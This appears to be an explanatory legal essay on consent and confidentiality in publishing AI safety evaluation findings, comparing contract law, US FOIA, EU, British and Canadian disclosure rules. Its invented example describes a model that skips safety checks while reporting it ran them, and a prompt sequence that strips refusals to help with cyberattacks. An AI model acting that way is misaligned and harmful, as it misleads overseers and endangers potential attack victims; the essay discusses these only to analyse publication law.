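# Confidentiality, consent and the publication of AI safety findings

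## What consent to publication means, and who can give it

Developers of advanced AI models often let outside bodies, called evaluators, test those models for dangerous abilities or for behaviour such as misleading users. Useful testing usually requires access to things the public cannot see, such as an unreleased model, internal documents or training records, which the developer shares in confidence. This causes difficulty when the evaluator wants to publish a finding that may matter to many people, because some of the evidence belongs to the developer, who would rather keep it private.

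Nuclear regulators, consumer-safety agencies and universities that run drug trials for a manufacturer all hold company secrets that bear on public safety. Their laws and contracts differ considerably in what effect they give a company's agreement or refusal to publish. In AI, the terms are newer and harder for outsiders to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, describes individually negotiated contracts under strict confidentiality, where sometimes even the evaluator's identity is not disclosed.

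In an invented example, an evaluator finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers. When told to run a set of safety checks, it skips some and reports that it ran them all. The evidence is of three kinds. Internal training notes show the stage at which the behaviour appeared and the training data that preceded it. Transcripts from a trial at a bank, one of the developer's customers, show the same behaviour in real work and contain the bank's account records. The evaluator has worked out a sequence of prompts that reliably triggers the behaviour but also removes the model's refusals to help with cyberattacks.

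The developer and the bank are both affected parties, meaning that publication would reveal their confidential information. The people whom a cyberattack might hit are not affected parties in this sense, because none of the information is theirs, though they may have more at stake than anyone.

### Where the duty to keep quiet comes from

The most familiar source of a duty of confidentiality is a contract, usually a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). *Model Collaboration Agreement 3* (2018), a template the UK government publishes for research by a university with a company, has the usual terms. It defines confidential information, forbids each side to disclose the other's or use it outside the project, and lists exceptions. A recipient may disclose what it already knew, what becomes public without a breach, what it gets from an outsider with no duty of secrecy, and what it works out independently.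 It may also disclose what a law or a court requires, or what the other side has approved in writing.

What a party must keep confidential depends on how the contract defines confidential information. Some parties treat everything they hand over as confidential and others only what they have marked, according to *University and business collaboration agreements*, the government's guidance to these templates. The results of the research can also be confidential, because a party's confidential information includes any results whose intellectual property it owns. The university owns the results in this template, but in a sister template for contract research the company owns them and the university is not allowed to publish academically. The evaluator in the example would want to know which kind of contract it had signed before it began testing.

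A duty of confidence can also arise without a contract. In *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), in the English High Court, an inventor had shared his moped design with a manufacturer during negotiations that failed, and the manufacturer then sold a moped with a piston of his design. Mr Justice Megarry held that such a claim normally needs confidential information, circumstances that create an obligation of confidence, and an unauthorised use that harms the person who shared the information. His test for the circumstances was whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. The inventor easily passed that test, but he was refused an injunction before trial because his evidence left it unclear how much of the design was already common in the moped trade, and nobody can claim confidence in public knowledge. The bank's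 position is stronger. It has signed nothing with the evaluator, but any reasonable person who received its account records would realise that they were confidential.

Trade-secret statutes protect a narrower class of information. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. The training notes probably qualify. Misappropriation includes disclosing a secret "without express or implied consent" when the discloser knew, or had reason to know, that it came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. This would cover any trade secrets in the bank's records, because the evaluator received those records through the developer. If the records name account holders, data-protection statutes also give those people rights.

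A contract may restrict even researchers who never sign an NDA. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a review of seven developers' policies, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much independent safety research.

### Consent, waiver and silence

Consent is the affected party's agreement to the publication of particular information. A developer might let an evaluator name a training stage but not describe the data used in it. Advance consent is given in a contract signed before anyone knows the findings. A party waives confidentiality by giving up the right to it altogether, through words or conduct, most simply when the party itself publishes the information. The waiver covers only what the party gave up. A developer that has described its training stages in a blog post cannot object when an evaluator repeats that description, but the data used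 in those stages may still be confidential.

Silence does not ordinarily give up a right, and *Model Collaboration Agreement 3* provides that a party does not waive a right by failing to enforce it or by delaying. But a rule can treat silence after notice as permission, and the same template does so for publication. The university sends the company details of a planned publication 30, 60 or 90 days ahead (the parties choose), and the company has 15 or 30 days to object. If it does not object, publication may proceed. An optional clause instead requires written consent to publish confidential information that the company brought to the project.

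American agencies do something similar when a member of the public requests a company's information under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the Department of Commerce's rule, published in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), the company has seven working days to object, and the department treats silence as no objection. This is less than consent, because the company has only lost its chance to argue and the agency still makes the decision.

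### Whose yes counts

The developer can release its own commercial secrets. If rivals profit from reading its training notes, the developer bears the loss, so it is entitled to accept that loss.

The developer cannot consent to publication on the bank's behalf unless the bank has authorised it to. It holds the bank's records under a duty of confidence, and it cannot release itself from that duty. Its own consent waives only its own claim to confidentiality. Even partners in a joint project cannot normally consent for each other. The UK template states that neither partner has authority to make commitments on the other's behalf. Publication therefore requires either the bank's consent or the removal of its data.

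There is nobody to ask for consent to publish the sequence of prompts, because the harm would fall on strangers and the developer's permission would not reduce it. Such material is common in safety work. Brundage and colleagues point out that in biosecurity even the test questions and answer keys may contain information unfit for wide publication. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help people defeat them. So an evaluator sometimes has a good reason to withhold material that is unrelated to consent. But a developer that is merely embarrassed can give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the difference without seeing the method, so someone other than the developer has to judge the danger.

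### Is a yes enough, and is a no enough?

People who ask whether the company agreed are often asking both whether its consent is enough to publish and whether its refusal is enough to withhold. The company's consent is more or less enough for publishing the training notes, but plainly not for the bank's records or the prompts. Whether its refusal is enough to withhold material differs a good deal between legal systems and contracts.

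Under a veto rule, nothing may be published unless the affected party consents. Vetoes can be broad, but the one in the UK template is narrow. It covers only confidential information that the company brought to the project and has not protected, or cannot protect, by a patent or similar registration. The company may delay publication of the results for a fixed period while someone applies for a patent, but it may not suppress them, or delay them because they are disappointing.

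Under a consultation rule, the affected party states its case and someone else decides. The US Department of Labor's rule on *Confidential commercial information*, in the eCFR, is a clear example. The department notifies the company that submitted the information, which may object in a detailed written statement explaining why the information is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. If the department decides to disclose anyway, it must tell the company in writing why it rejected each objection, what it will release and on what date. The company then has time to go to court.

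An official who rejects an objection in this way has usually concluded that the information was not entitled to protection. A safety override goes further and permits the publication of validly confidential information when health, safety or some other public interest outweighs the confidentiality.

English judges have long had a general power of this kind, and *ABC & Others v Telegraph Media Group Limited* (2018), in the Court of Appeal, shows how they use it. A newspaper wanted to report allegations of misconduct that five employees had made against a senior executive. All five had settled their complaints for substantial payments, under agreements with NDAs. The court started from the principle, set out in the *Spycatcher* litigation of the 1980s, that the public interest in keeping confidences may give way to a stronger public interest in disclosure. The court has to ask whether breaching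 the duty would itself be in the public interest, not just whether the subject is. For example, a newspaper may not print a budget speech that a typist sells to it the day before delivery, even though the speech is of great public interest.

The court held that a signed NDA arguably adds weight to the duty, and more so when it settles a dispute and the signatories had independent legal advice. The court also considered the employees' wishes. One was content with publication if it left out their name, two supported the companies' request for an injunction, and one did not support it. The court counted the two supporters as a factor that the judge below had apparently overlooked, but no one's wishes alone decided the case. After weighing these factors, the court sided with the companies and barred publication until a speedy trial.

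It is uncertain how far the court's reasoning applies to the evaluator. The evaluator's NDA does not settle a lawsuit, so the court's respect for settlements does not directly apply, though a developer could argue that it would stop giving evaluators access if it could not rely on confidentiality. The court also gave weight to the fact that publication is irreversible, which is a fair reason for delay when the subject is past misconduct but a weaker one when the developer may release the model next month.

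European Union law has a firmer rule, but it is less clear which AI safety findings it covers. Disclosing a trade secret in breach of a contract is normally unlawful under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex. But Article 5 of the directive requires courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim if the disclosure was an exercise of free expression, or if it revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and the discloser acted to protect the general public interest. A model may deceive its testers without misconduct by anybody, in which case the evaluator would have to rely on free expression. The English judges took a wider view of the public interest, in which they included debate about what standards of conduct ought to be.

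### The conclusion and the evidence for it

The evaluator can avoid much of the conflict in the example by separating its conclusion from its evidence. It can publish the conclusion, that the model reported safety checks it had not run, without publishing the training notes, the account records or the prompts.

Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on this separation. The developer's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, its conclusions and the level of confidence in them. The auditor would attest that any summary the company publishes is fair. Disputes over what to redact before publication would go to arbitration.

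When a conclusion is published without the evidence behind it, readers must take it on trust, and a redaction can change what it appears to mean. If the withheld notes show that a model's deception increased with every round of training, a reader who learns only that the model sometimes deceives will worry too little. The conclusion can also reveal confidential information, since reporting that an unreleased model deceives its testers reveals that the model exists. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by sharing less with evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. However, evaluators cannot base conclusions on information they haven't seen.

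Contracts also differ in what they let the developer do with a draft. A review right lets it read and comment on the report before publication, while an approval right lets it block all or part of the report. The wording of contracts such as OpenAI's can determine which right a developer has. Brundage and colleagues favour review, in which the company may correct factual errors, respond to preliminary conclusions and, where appropriate, have its objections included in the final record with the auditor's replies. They also recognise that review might become more than a chance to comment, since an auditor may suspect that future work or access depends on favourable findings. An auditor with that suspicion may treat the company's comments as instructions.

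### Agreeing before the result is known

A party that consents after the testing knows exactly what it is agreeing to, which is normally good, but the public can be misled if parties withhold bad results. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious deception in four, and the developers of three of those four refuse publication. Readers then see seven reports, only one of them on a model with serious deception. Every published report is accurate, but the published rate is one in seven when the true rate is four in ten.

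Advance consent prevents this because the developer commits before it knows what kind of result it will get. Under the UK template, for example, university staff and students may publish unless the company objects in time and on one of the permitted grounds. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors set their questions and criteria for success before seeing any results. The developer's commitment has to be binding, because a right to withdraw quietly before publication would allow the same selection.

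A developer has good reason to object to giving blanket consent, before testing, to publication of the evidence. It cannot know then which of its secrets the evidence will contain, and if it had to agree to the release of all of them, it would sensibly show the evaluator less. This objection has much less force against advance consent to publication of the conclusion, which the developer can give at the outset while keeping the right to object later to particular details, for reasons listed in the contract. Under either arrangement, someone still has to ask the bank for its consent, because it signed nothing.

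## Nuclear safety reports and the US Freedom of Information Act

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit body to which every operator in the country belonged. INPO collected accounts of significant events at the plants, including candid comments from employees, and turned them into safety reports for its members. It also gave the reports voluntarily to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, on the explicit understanding that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

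In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the campaigner Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The NRC refused and the group sued. The case went back and forth between two courts until 1992, when the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

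### What counts as confidential

The NRC relied on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". Most disputes are about the second category, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. Courts read "commercial" broadly: INPO was a nonprofit, but its reports counted as commercial because their release could affect the fortunes of its member power companies. But in 2013 a trial court held that information is not commercial merely because it could damage a company's reputation.

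The Act does not define "confidential", but the D.C. Circuit did in 1974, in a case about the accounts that businesses operating in national parks had to file with the Park Service. Information was confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. Because filing was mandatory, releasing the accounts would presumably not stop the government from getting them, so only competitive harm could justify secrecy.

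This test was hard to apply to INPO's reports because INPO gave them freely, but the NRC had the power to order the plant operators to produce them. A panel of three appeals judges therefore held in 1987 that the NRC could not claim it would lose the information, and would have to show that reports obtained another way would be worth less. In 1991 a second panel wanted testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts. The full court then set that decision aside, reheard the case and decided it without the testimony.

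### The argument that disclosure deters sharing

The full court kept the 1974 test for information that the law compels a company to supply. It adopted a test that is much easier to meet for information that a company volunteers, which is confidential if the provider does not normally make that sort of thing public. Judge Buckley, writing for the majority, reasoned that the government needs compelled information to be reliable and volunteered information to keep coming. He called it common sense that people whose confidences an agency has betrayed "will, in all likelihood, refuse further cooperation".

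Disclosure might lead INPO to stop sending its reports to the NRC, or plant employees to stop speaking frankly to INPO. An order could make INPO produce the reports, but it could not make employees volunteer awkward details. The trial judge had recognised this when he wrote that compulsion was "less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness". The loss of candour is the better argument for secrecy, and the 1991 panel had wanted evidence for it. Under the new test, the court presumed the harm, and the agency had to prove only that the provider customarily kept such information from the public.

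The campaign group objected that the test would encourage collusion, because an agency with the power to demand information could agree to accept it voluntarily instead, and the public would lose access. The group alleged that this had already happened, saying that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO took on the voluntary system. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information. This reading of the statute is hard to fault, but it means that a regulator's choice between requiring information and requesting it can determine what the public may read.

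A company's answers could count as voluntary even if it might not have felt free to ignore a request from its regulator. In a case decided by the D.C. Circuit (2001), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had asked car makers and importers for information about airbags without having the authority to enforce the request. The court therefore treated their answers as voluntary and applied the easier test for keeping them confidential.

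In her dissent in *Critical Mass*, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, argued that the new test left nobody to check whether a company's custom was reasonable. A company could make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it for long enough. She also thought the majority had overlooked the Act's purpose, which was to show the public how well agencies do their work. Reports on serious events at nuclear plants, together with the NRC's response to them, would have shown that.

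Her most telling example was a case about silicone breast implants. A manufacturer had voluntarily given the Food and Drug Administration animal test results and surveys of consumer complaints, and a trial court, applying the 1974 test, had found that no exemption protected them. The results and surveys reflected badly on the product, and Ginsburg pointed out that companies do not customarily publish such information. A test based on custom will therefore tend to protect unfavourable findings better than favourable ones.

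The court held only that Exemption 4 covered the reports, not that INPO's refusal bound the NRC. For the campaign group, the result was the same as if INPO had a veto, since INPO had not consented and the group got nothing. The majority did not weigh the reports' importance for safety against their confidentiality, because Exemption 4 contains no safety override.

### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court replaced the 1974 test in 2019, in a case about food stamp data. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in food stamps. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), a commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, describes the litigation that followed. The trial court found that disclosure would probably cause the shops some commercial harm, but not "substantial" harm, and ordered the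 department to release the data. When the department decided not to appeal, the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, intervened and appealed in its place. It lost and took the case to the Supreme Court. It won there by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

Justice Gorsuch's opinion reasoned that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed the Act in 1966, and that no dictionary from the time mentioned substantial competitive harm. Under that meaning, the owner must customarily keep the information private, and the recipient may also need to have given some assurance of secrecy. The Court did not decide whether this assurance is required because the department had long promised retailers that it would keep their data private, so the grocers would have won either way.

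Courts have not settled whether information counts as confidential only if the government gave an assurance of secrecy. If no assurance is necessary, a company can make its information confidential by customarily keeping it private, but if one is necessary, an agency can keep records open to release by declining to give it. The Department of Justice reports that the federal trial court in Washington treats the lack of an assurance as one factor among several, while other courts have assumed, without deciding, that an assurance is required. Courts have also accepted implied assurances.

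Courts have been more consistent where an agency indicated that it would disclose information rather than keep it confidential. In one California case, the Department of Labor had said that it intended to post the information online, and the court held that this was decisive. Such a warning can work much like advance consent when the company is free not to submit anything, but it is harder to call it consent when the law requires the submission.

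The Washington trial court has also concluded that, since *Argus Leader*, the customary-treatment test from *Critical Mass* applies to information that companies must supply as well as information they volunteer. The D.C. Circuit had justified the test by the danger that companies would otherwise stop volunteering information.

### Foreseeable harm

Congress had meanwhile brought back a requirement of harm by amending FOIA in 2016. Under the amendment, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The amendment did not govern *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had made its request in 2011.

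Courts disagree about what counts as harm. The trial court in Washington requires the agency to explain how disclosure would harm a protected interest, for instance by causing genuine harm to the company's business that would dissuade others from submitting similar information. It took the phrase "genuine harm" from Justice Breyer's partial dissent in *Argus Leader*, which Justice Ginsburg had joined. Breyer had objected to making FOIA unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so". The federal appeals court in New York also looks for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A trial court in northern California decided instead that the loss of privacy is itself the harm. This interpretation makes the requirement almost redundant, since disclosing private information always ends its privacy.

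Under the stricter reading, an agency must give details of the harm it foresees. In a 2022 case against the Federal Communications Commission, the Washington court accepted that the agency could reasonably fear that companies would become less candid, but found its account of competitive harm too vague to win at that stage. If the INPO dispute arose today, the NRC would easily prove that INPO kept its reports private. It would then have to explain what harm it foresaw, and the testimony that the 1991 panel asked for would be useful again.

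### Notice, objection and the right to sue

An agency often cannot tell which parts of a company's records are sensitive, so President Reagan's Executive Order 12600 (Reagan Library, 1987) directs agencies to set up procedures for asking the company that supplied them, known in FOIA practice as the "submitter". When someone requests records containing the submitter's confidential commercial information and the agency thinks it may have to release them, the agency notifies the submitter. The submitter then has a reasonable time to object to the release of particular portions and explain why.

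The agency considers those grounds and decides whether to release the records. The Department of Justice explained at the time of the order that the company was entitled to notice and "an opportunity to object to disclosure before an agency makes a possible disclosure determination". An agency that decides to release the records despite the company's objection must give it written reasons and enough time to go to court, as under the Department of Labor's rule.

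The company's right to sue comes from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a government contractor, wanted to stop a defence agency from releasing data about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so a company cannot use FOIA to block a release. But it can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must act. Lawyers call this a "reverse FOIA" suit.

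In such a suit the company's best argument is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a wide range of business information unless the law authorises them to. Before 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covered at least everything within Exemption 4, so an agency could not release information it found to be confidential unless another law permitted it. *Argus Leader* widened Exemption 4, so the Act may no longer cover everything within it, and the Department of Justice treats the point as unsettled. Some safety agencies have a separate power to publish over a company's objection.

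The agency must consult the company, but it decides whether the information is confidential and is not bound by the company's objection. If the information is confidential and the Trade Secrets Act covers it, the agency needs the company's consent or some other legal authority to publish it, which can give the company something close to a veto.

Consent removes the secrecy on which the exemption depends. In *Herrick v. Garvey* (2002), a case about the plans of an antique aircraft, the federal appeals court in Denver said that documents are no longer secret once their owner has allowed the government to lend or release them to the public. The owner had later withdrawn its permission, and the court upheld the secrecy of the plans. But the requester had not challenged the withdrawal, so the court did not decide whether withdrawing permission can restore secrecy, or whether it can do so after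 somebody has requested the documents.

A company that objects to the release of its records needs evidence to support its objection. Courts expect sworn statements with specific facts, such as who has access to the records and whether the company marks them as confidential, and they have rejected unsworn letters from companies as hearsay. Not responding is also risky, because it leaves the government without the company's evidence. Under the Department of Commerce's rule, a company that misses the deadline loses its chance to argue. If the department withholds the records anyway and the requester sues, the department must prove that the company kept them private. In a 2022 case, the Department of Agriculture offered its own impression of how an industry regarded its information, but the court wanted evidence from the information's owners.

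### Test results held by the government's AI tester

The Commerce rule also applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models, because CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI was previously called the US AI Safety Institute, and under that name it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI will test models before release and do related research, and that it has renegotiated the earlier partnerships.

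Suppose CAISI was the evaluator that found the model skipping safety checks and reporting that it had run them, and a journalist requests CAISI's files. Exemption 4 would almost certainly cover the developer's training notes. It would almost certainly cover the bank's records too, if the bank keeps them private, because the exemption also protects commercial information that one party supplies about another.

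Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", and a federal agency is not a person for this purpose. In 1969 a court found that the exemption did not cover data from hearing aid tests that the Veterans Administration had run with its own staff and equipment, because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. On that reasoning, a developer could not use Exemption 4 to keep CAISI's own test results secret merely because the tested model belonged to the developer.

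Later cases are less favourable to disclosure. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held in 2004 that government inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins, made during visits to its plant, counted as obtained from the company. A Washington court reached a similar result in 2021 for the aviation regulator's comments on an aircraft maker's submissions, because readers could have worked out the maker's information from them. A model already on sale resembles the hearing aids, since anyone can buy access and test it. An unreleased model that a developer lends to CAISI in confidence is closer to the raisins. The developer would have more trouble calling the results a trade secret, because FOIA's narrow definition covers how a company makes a product and not how the product performs, as the D.C. Circuit found in the airbag case.

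The legal form of CAISI's agreements could change this analysis. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, which have their own secrecy provisions in 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The laboratory may not disclose confidential commercial information it obtains from the company. For up to five years, its director may also protect results of the joint research that would have been confidential if the company had supplied them, and exempt them from FOIA. This would close the gap left by the hearing-aid case. However, protection of the government's own results is at the director's discretion, and the company has no right to it under the statute.

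A memorandum of understanding is not ordinarily an agreement of this kind. But the statute covers any agreement in which a federal laboratory provides staff, facilities or other resources (though not money) for specified research, and an outside party also contributes resources. An arrangement in which the developer provides a model and CAISI provides the testers might therefore qualify, whatever its title. NIST calls the 2026 arrangements "agreements", which could describe either form.

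The agreements' terms on publication matter just as much. A promise of secrecy would give developers a government assurance of confidentiality, which *Argus Leader* left open as a possible requirement. A statement that CAISI will publish its conclusions would, on the lower courts' reasoning, make it hard for a developer to claim later that those conclusions were confidential. Anyone could request the agreements under FOIA to find out which applies. In 2016 a New York court held that terms the government had negotiated with its contractors were not obtained from a person and so received no special treatment, although courts have ruled differently where a negotiated figure came originally from the company.

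The deterrence argument is in one respect stronger for CAISI than it was for the NRC. The NRC could have ordered the plant operators to hand over their reports, while CAISI gets its access by agreement, and a developer that regretted cooperating could share less with the next team of testers. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has raised the same worry about its own work. But the argument applies mainly to material from the developer, such as training notes and frank explanations from its staff. It is a weaker reason not to publish a conclusion that CAISI reached through its own tests, particularly if CAISI told the developer beforehand that it would publish.

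## "Prior agreement" in European, British and Canadian disclosure law

Citizens and residents of the European Union may ask its institutions for any document they hold, including documents that outsiders have given them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) governs these requests and lists the exceptions that allow an institution to refuse. Under Article 4(5), a member state may ask an institution not to release a document originating from that state "without its prior agreement". In *Sweden v Commission* (2007), the European Court of Justice rejected the view of the European Commission and the EU's lower court that this provision gives member states a veto.

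### The Hamburg runway letters

The dispute began with a plan to enlarge an Airbus factory in Hamburg and extend its runway by filling in part of the Elbe estuary. The site was a protected natural habitat, so Germany needed an opinion from the Commission, which supported the project in April 2000. In December 2001 IFAW, an animal welfare charity, asked the Commission for the letters it had received about the project from the German government, the German Chancellor and the city of Hamburg. The Commission consulted Germany, which asked it not to release the letters. It then refused the request, saying that Germany's objection left it no choice.

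The lower court upheld the refusal in 2004. It reasoned that the words "prior agreement" would have no effect if the Commission could release a document after the state had objected. It therefore treated Germany's request as an instruction. Germany did not have to give reasons, the Commission could not ask whether secrecy was justified, and German law alone determined whether the public could see the letters. Sweden appealed, with support from Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands. The Commission, Spain and the United Kingdom defended the judgment.

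The European Court of Justice agreed with the lower court that a member state has more than a right to be heard, because an agreement is legally different from an opinion. Once the state has made a request under Article 4(5), the institution needs its agreement to disclose the document. But the Court held that the state may not refuse for just any reason. The EU previously had an "authorship rule", under which an institution sent anyone who wanted an outsider's document to the author. The 2001 regulation abolished that rule, and an unlimited veto would have partly restored it. The veto would also have been very broad, because states supply much of the evidence on which EU decisions rest, and a document "originates" from a state whenever the state hands it over, whoever wrote it.

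The court therefore held that a state may object only under the exceptions listed in the regulation, which include public security, privacy, commercial interests and legal advice. It described the state's agreement as a form of assent confirming that none of those exceptions applies. A state that objects must say which exception it relies on and why. If it gives no reasons even after the institution expressly asks for them, and the institution itself finds that no exception applies, the institution must release the document.

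If a member state gives proper reasons for its objection, the institution must still refuse to release the document. The institution must check that the reasons exist and repeat them in its decision, so that the applicant can challenge them. The EU's courts can then decide whether the exception applied. This gives a member state a good deal of power, since a weak but properly worded objection will hold until somebody sues. The charity waited six years for its judgment, which annulled the Commission's refusal but did not itself release the letters.

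Companies have no such power. Under Article 4(4), an institution that receives a request for an outsider's document consults the outsider about whether an exception applies, unless the answer is already clear, and then decides for itself. A company will usually rely on the exception for commercial interests, which does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, such as safety. The same override applies when a member state relies on commercial interests, but not when it relies on public security.

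An AI developer might try to get around this through a national regulator. If the regulator forwarded the developer's report to the Commission, the report would count as originating from a member state under Article 4(5), and the developer could ask that state to object. The objection would still need to fit one of the exceptions, although the EU's AI Act has its own confidentiality rules.

The regulation's one real veto is in Article 9, which allows the release of certain classified documents only with the originator's consent. These documents protect essential interests such as defence, and their originators can be EU bodies, governments or international organisations. The drafters evidently knew how to make consent an absolute condition, but they did not give companies this veto.

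### Laws that write consent into the exemption

Some disclosure laws mention the supplier's consent in the exemption itself. *The Environmental Information Regulations 2004* (2004) give the British public access to environmental information that public authorities hold. Regulation 12(5)(f) makes an exception for the interests of anyone who volunteered the information, but only if that person has not consented to disclosure.

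A supplier's refusal to consent is not enough to keep the information secret. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's information laws, sets out five questions in *Interests of the person who provided the information to the public authority* (2015). The authority has to ask whether disclosure would harm the supplier, whether any public authority could have compelled the supplier to hand the information over, whether the authority was entitled to disclose it anyway, whether the supplier has consented, and whether the public interest favours secrecy.

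On the first question, the harm must be real and more likely than not. If a supplier claims harm without explaining it, the authority should ask for an explanation. One regional development agency lost its case because it could not show that disclosure would damage the organisations that had volunteered environmental reports to it.

On the second question, the British rule is the opposite of the American one in *Critical Mass*. The exception does not cover information that an authority could have compelled a company to supply, even if the authority only requested it. In a 2012 case about Shropshire Council, a company had supplied a schedule of works without being legally obliged to. A tribunal held that the exception did not apply, because an authority could have compelled the company to supply the schedule under environmental legislation.

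The ICO advises authorities to ask the supplier about consent when they receive the information, and again when somebody requests it, because circumstances may have changed. A supplier that says nothing has not consented. But if the authority owes no duty of confidence and the supplier has not specifically objected, the ICO considers the authority able to release the information without express consent.

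Even when a supplier has refused consent and would suffer harm, the authority must weigh the public interest, starting from a presumption in favour of disclosure. It may consider the risk that people will stop volunteering information. The weight of that risk depends on how much the authority needs the information and how easily its suppliers would be put off. The ICO gives the risk little weight for lobbyists, who supply information to advance their own cause and will probably continue. AI developers fall between lobbyists and suppliers who are easily put off, since they benefit from a government's tests of their models but can manage without them.

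The ICO sees a strong public interest in disclosing scientific information from experts, including health and safety information. However, authorities can sometimes withhold information that bears on safety. After a fire at a battery storage site in Liverpool in 2020, Alan Smith asked the local fire authority for its correspondence with the energy company. Solicitors Journal's *Smith v The Information Commissioner* reports that a tribunal let the authority withhold technical information under a confidentiality exception, despite the concerns about public safety.

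Section 20(1) of Canada's Access to Information Act requires a government institution to withhold a company's trade secrets, confidential technical or commercial information that the company supplied, and information whose release could be expected to cause the company material financial loss or damage its competitive position. A separate clause, section 20(5), allows the institution to release any of this if the company consents, but does not require it to.

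If the company refuses, the institution may still release the information under section 20(6) in the interest of public health, public safety or the environment, if that interest clearly outweighs the harm to the company. This override does not cover trade secrets, so the company's refusal to release those is close to a veto. However, the institution decides what counts as a trade secret after hearing the company, which can go to the Federal Court if it disagrees.

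Another Canadian provision, section 20(2), bears more directly on safety testing. It bars an institution from using these protections to withhold the results of product or environmental testing that the government carried out, unless it did the testing for an outside client for a fee. When it releases the results, the institution must also explain the methods. The provision expressly settles a question that an American court had to work out in the hearing aid case. It is less certain whether an evaluation of an AI model would count as product testing, particularly if the model was not yet on sale.

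Guidance from the Information Commissioner of Western Australia states the general principle that the people and companies an agency consults have no veto. An agency there must take reasonable steps to get a company's views before releasing its commercial information, but the agency makes the decision, and the company may then seek a review. If the requester shows that the company consents, the exemption for commercial information no longer applies.

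### Breach of confidence and commercial harm in British law

The results of an AI safety test will rarely be environmental information, so a British request for them would normally fall under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Consent affects both of the exemptions that a developer would most naturally rely on, although neither mentions it.

Section 41 covers information that an authority obtained from somebody else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that that person or anyone else could sue over. A developer that has agreed to publication can no longer sue over it, but in the invented example section 41 would still protect the bank's account records, because the bank could sue.

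A developer's refusal is not decisive under section 41 either. The exemption has no separate public-interest test, but a claim for breach of confidence fails if the public interest justified the breach. The authority therefore has to predict how a court would weigh confidentiality against the public interest, as the Court of Appeal did in the *Telegraph* case.

Section 43 protects trade secrets, as well as information whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests, including the authority's own. A developer's consent is good evidence that release would not harm the developer, though the authority might still fear harm to itself. An objection carries weight only to the extent that it explains the harm. Even if harm is likely, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

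Contracts get less protection than the information that companies supply under them. The ICO explains that regulation 12(5)(f) does not cover wording that an authority and a company negotiated together, because the company did not provide it. The Information Tribunal took a similar view of section 41 in 2006, in a case about Derry City Council's agreement with Ryanair. A developer would therefore find it difficult to use section 41 to hide the publication terms it had negotiated with a government evaluator, and would have to show under section 43 that revealing them would harm its business.

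### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models for the British government. It started in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is now part of the Cabinet Office, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. It has no power to demand access to a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without giving the institute a chance to test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called in July for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

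The AI Safety Institute's published policy restricts publication by type of information and does not mention developers' consent. The institute (2024) said it aimed to publish a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests.

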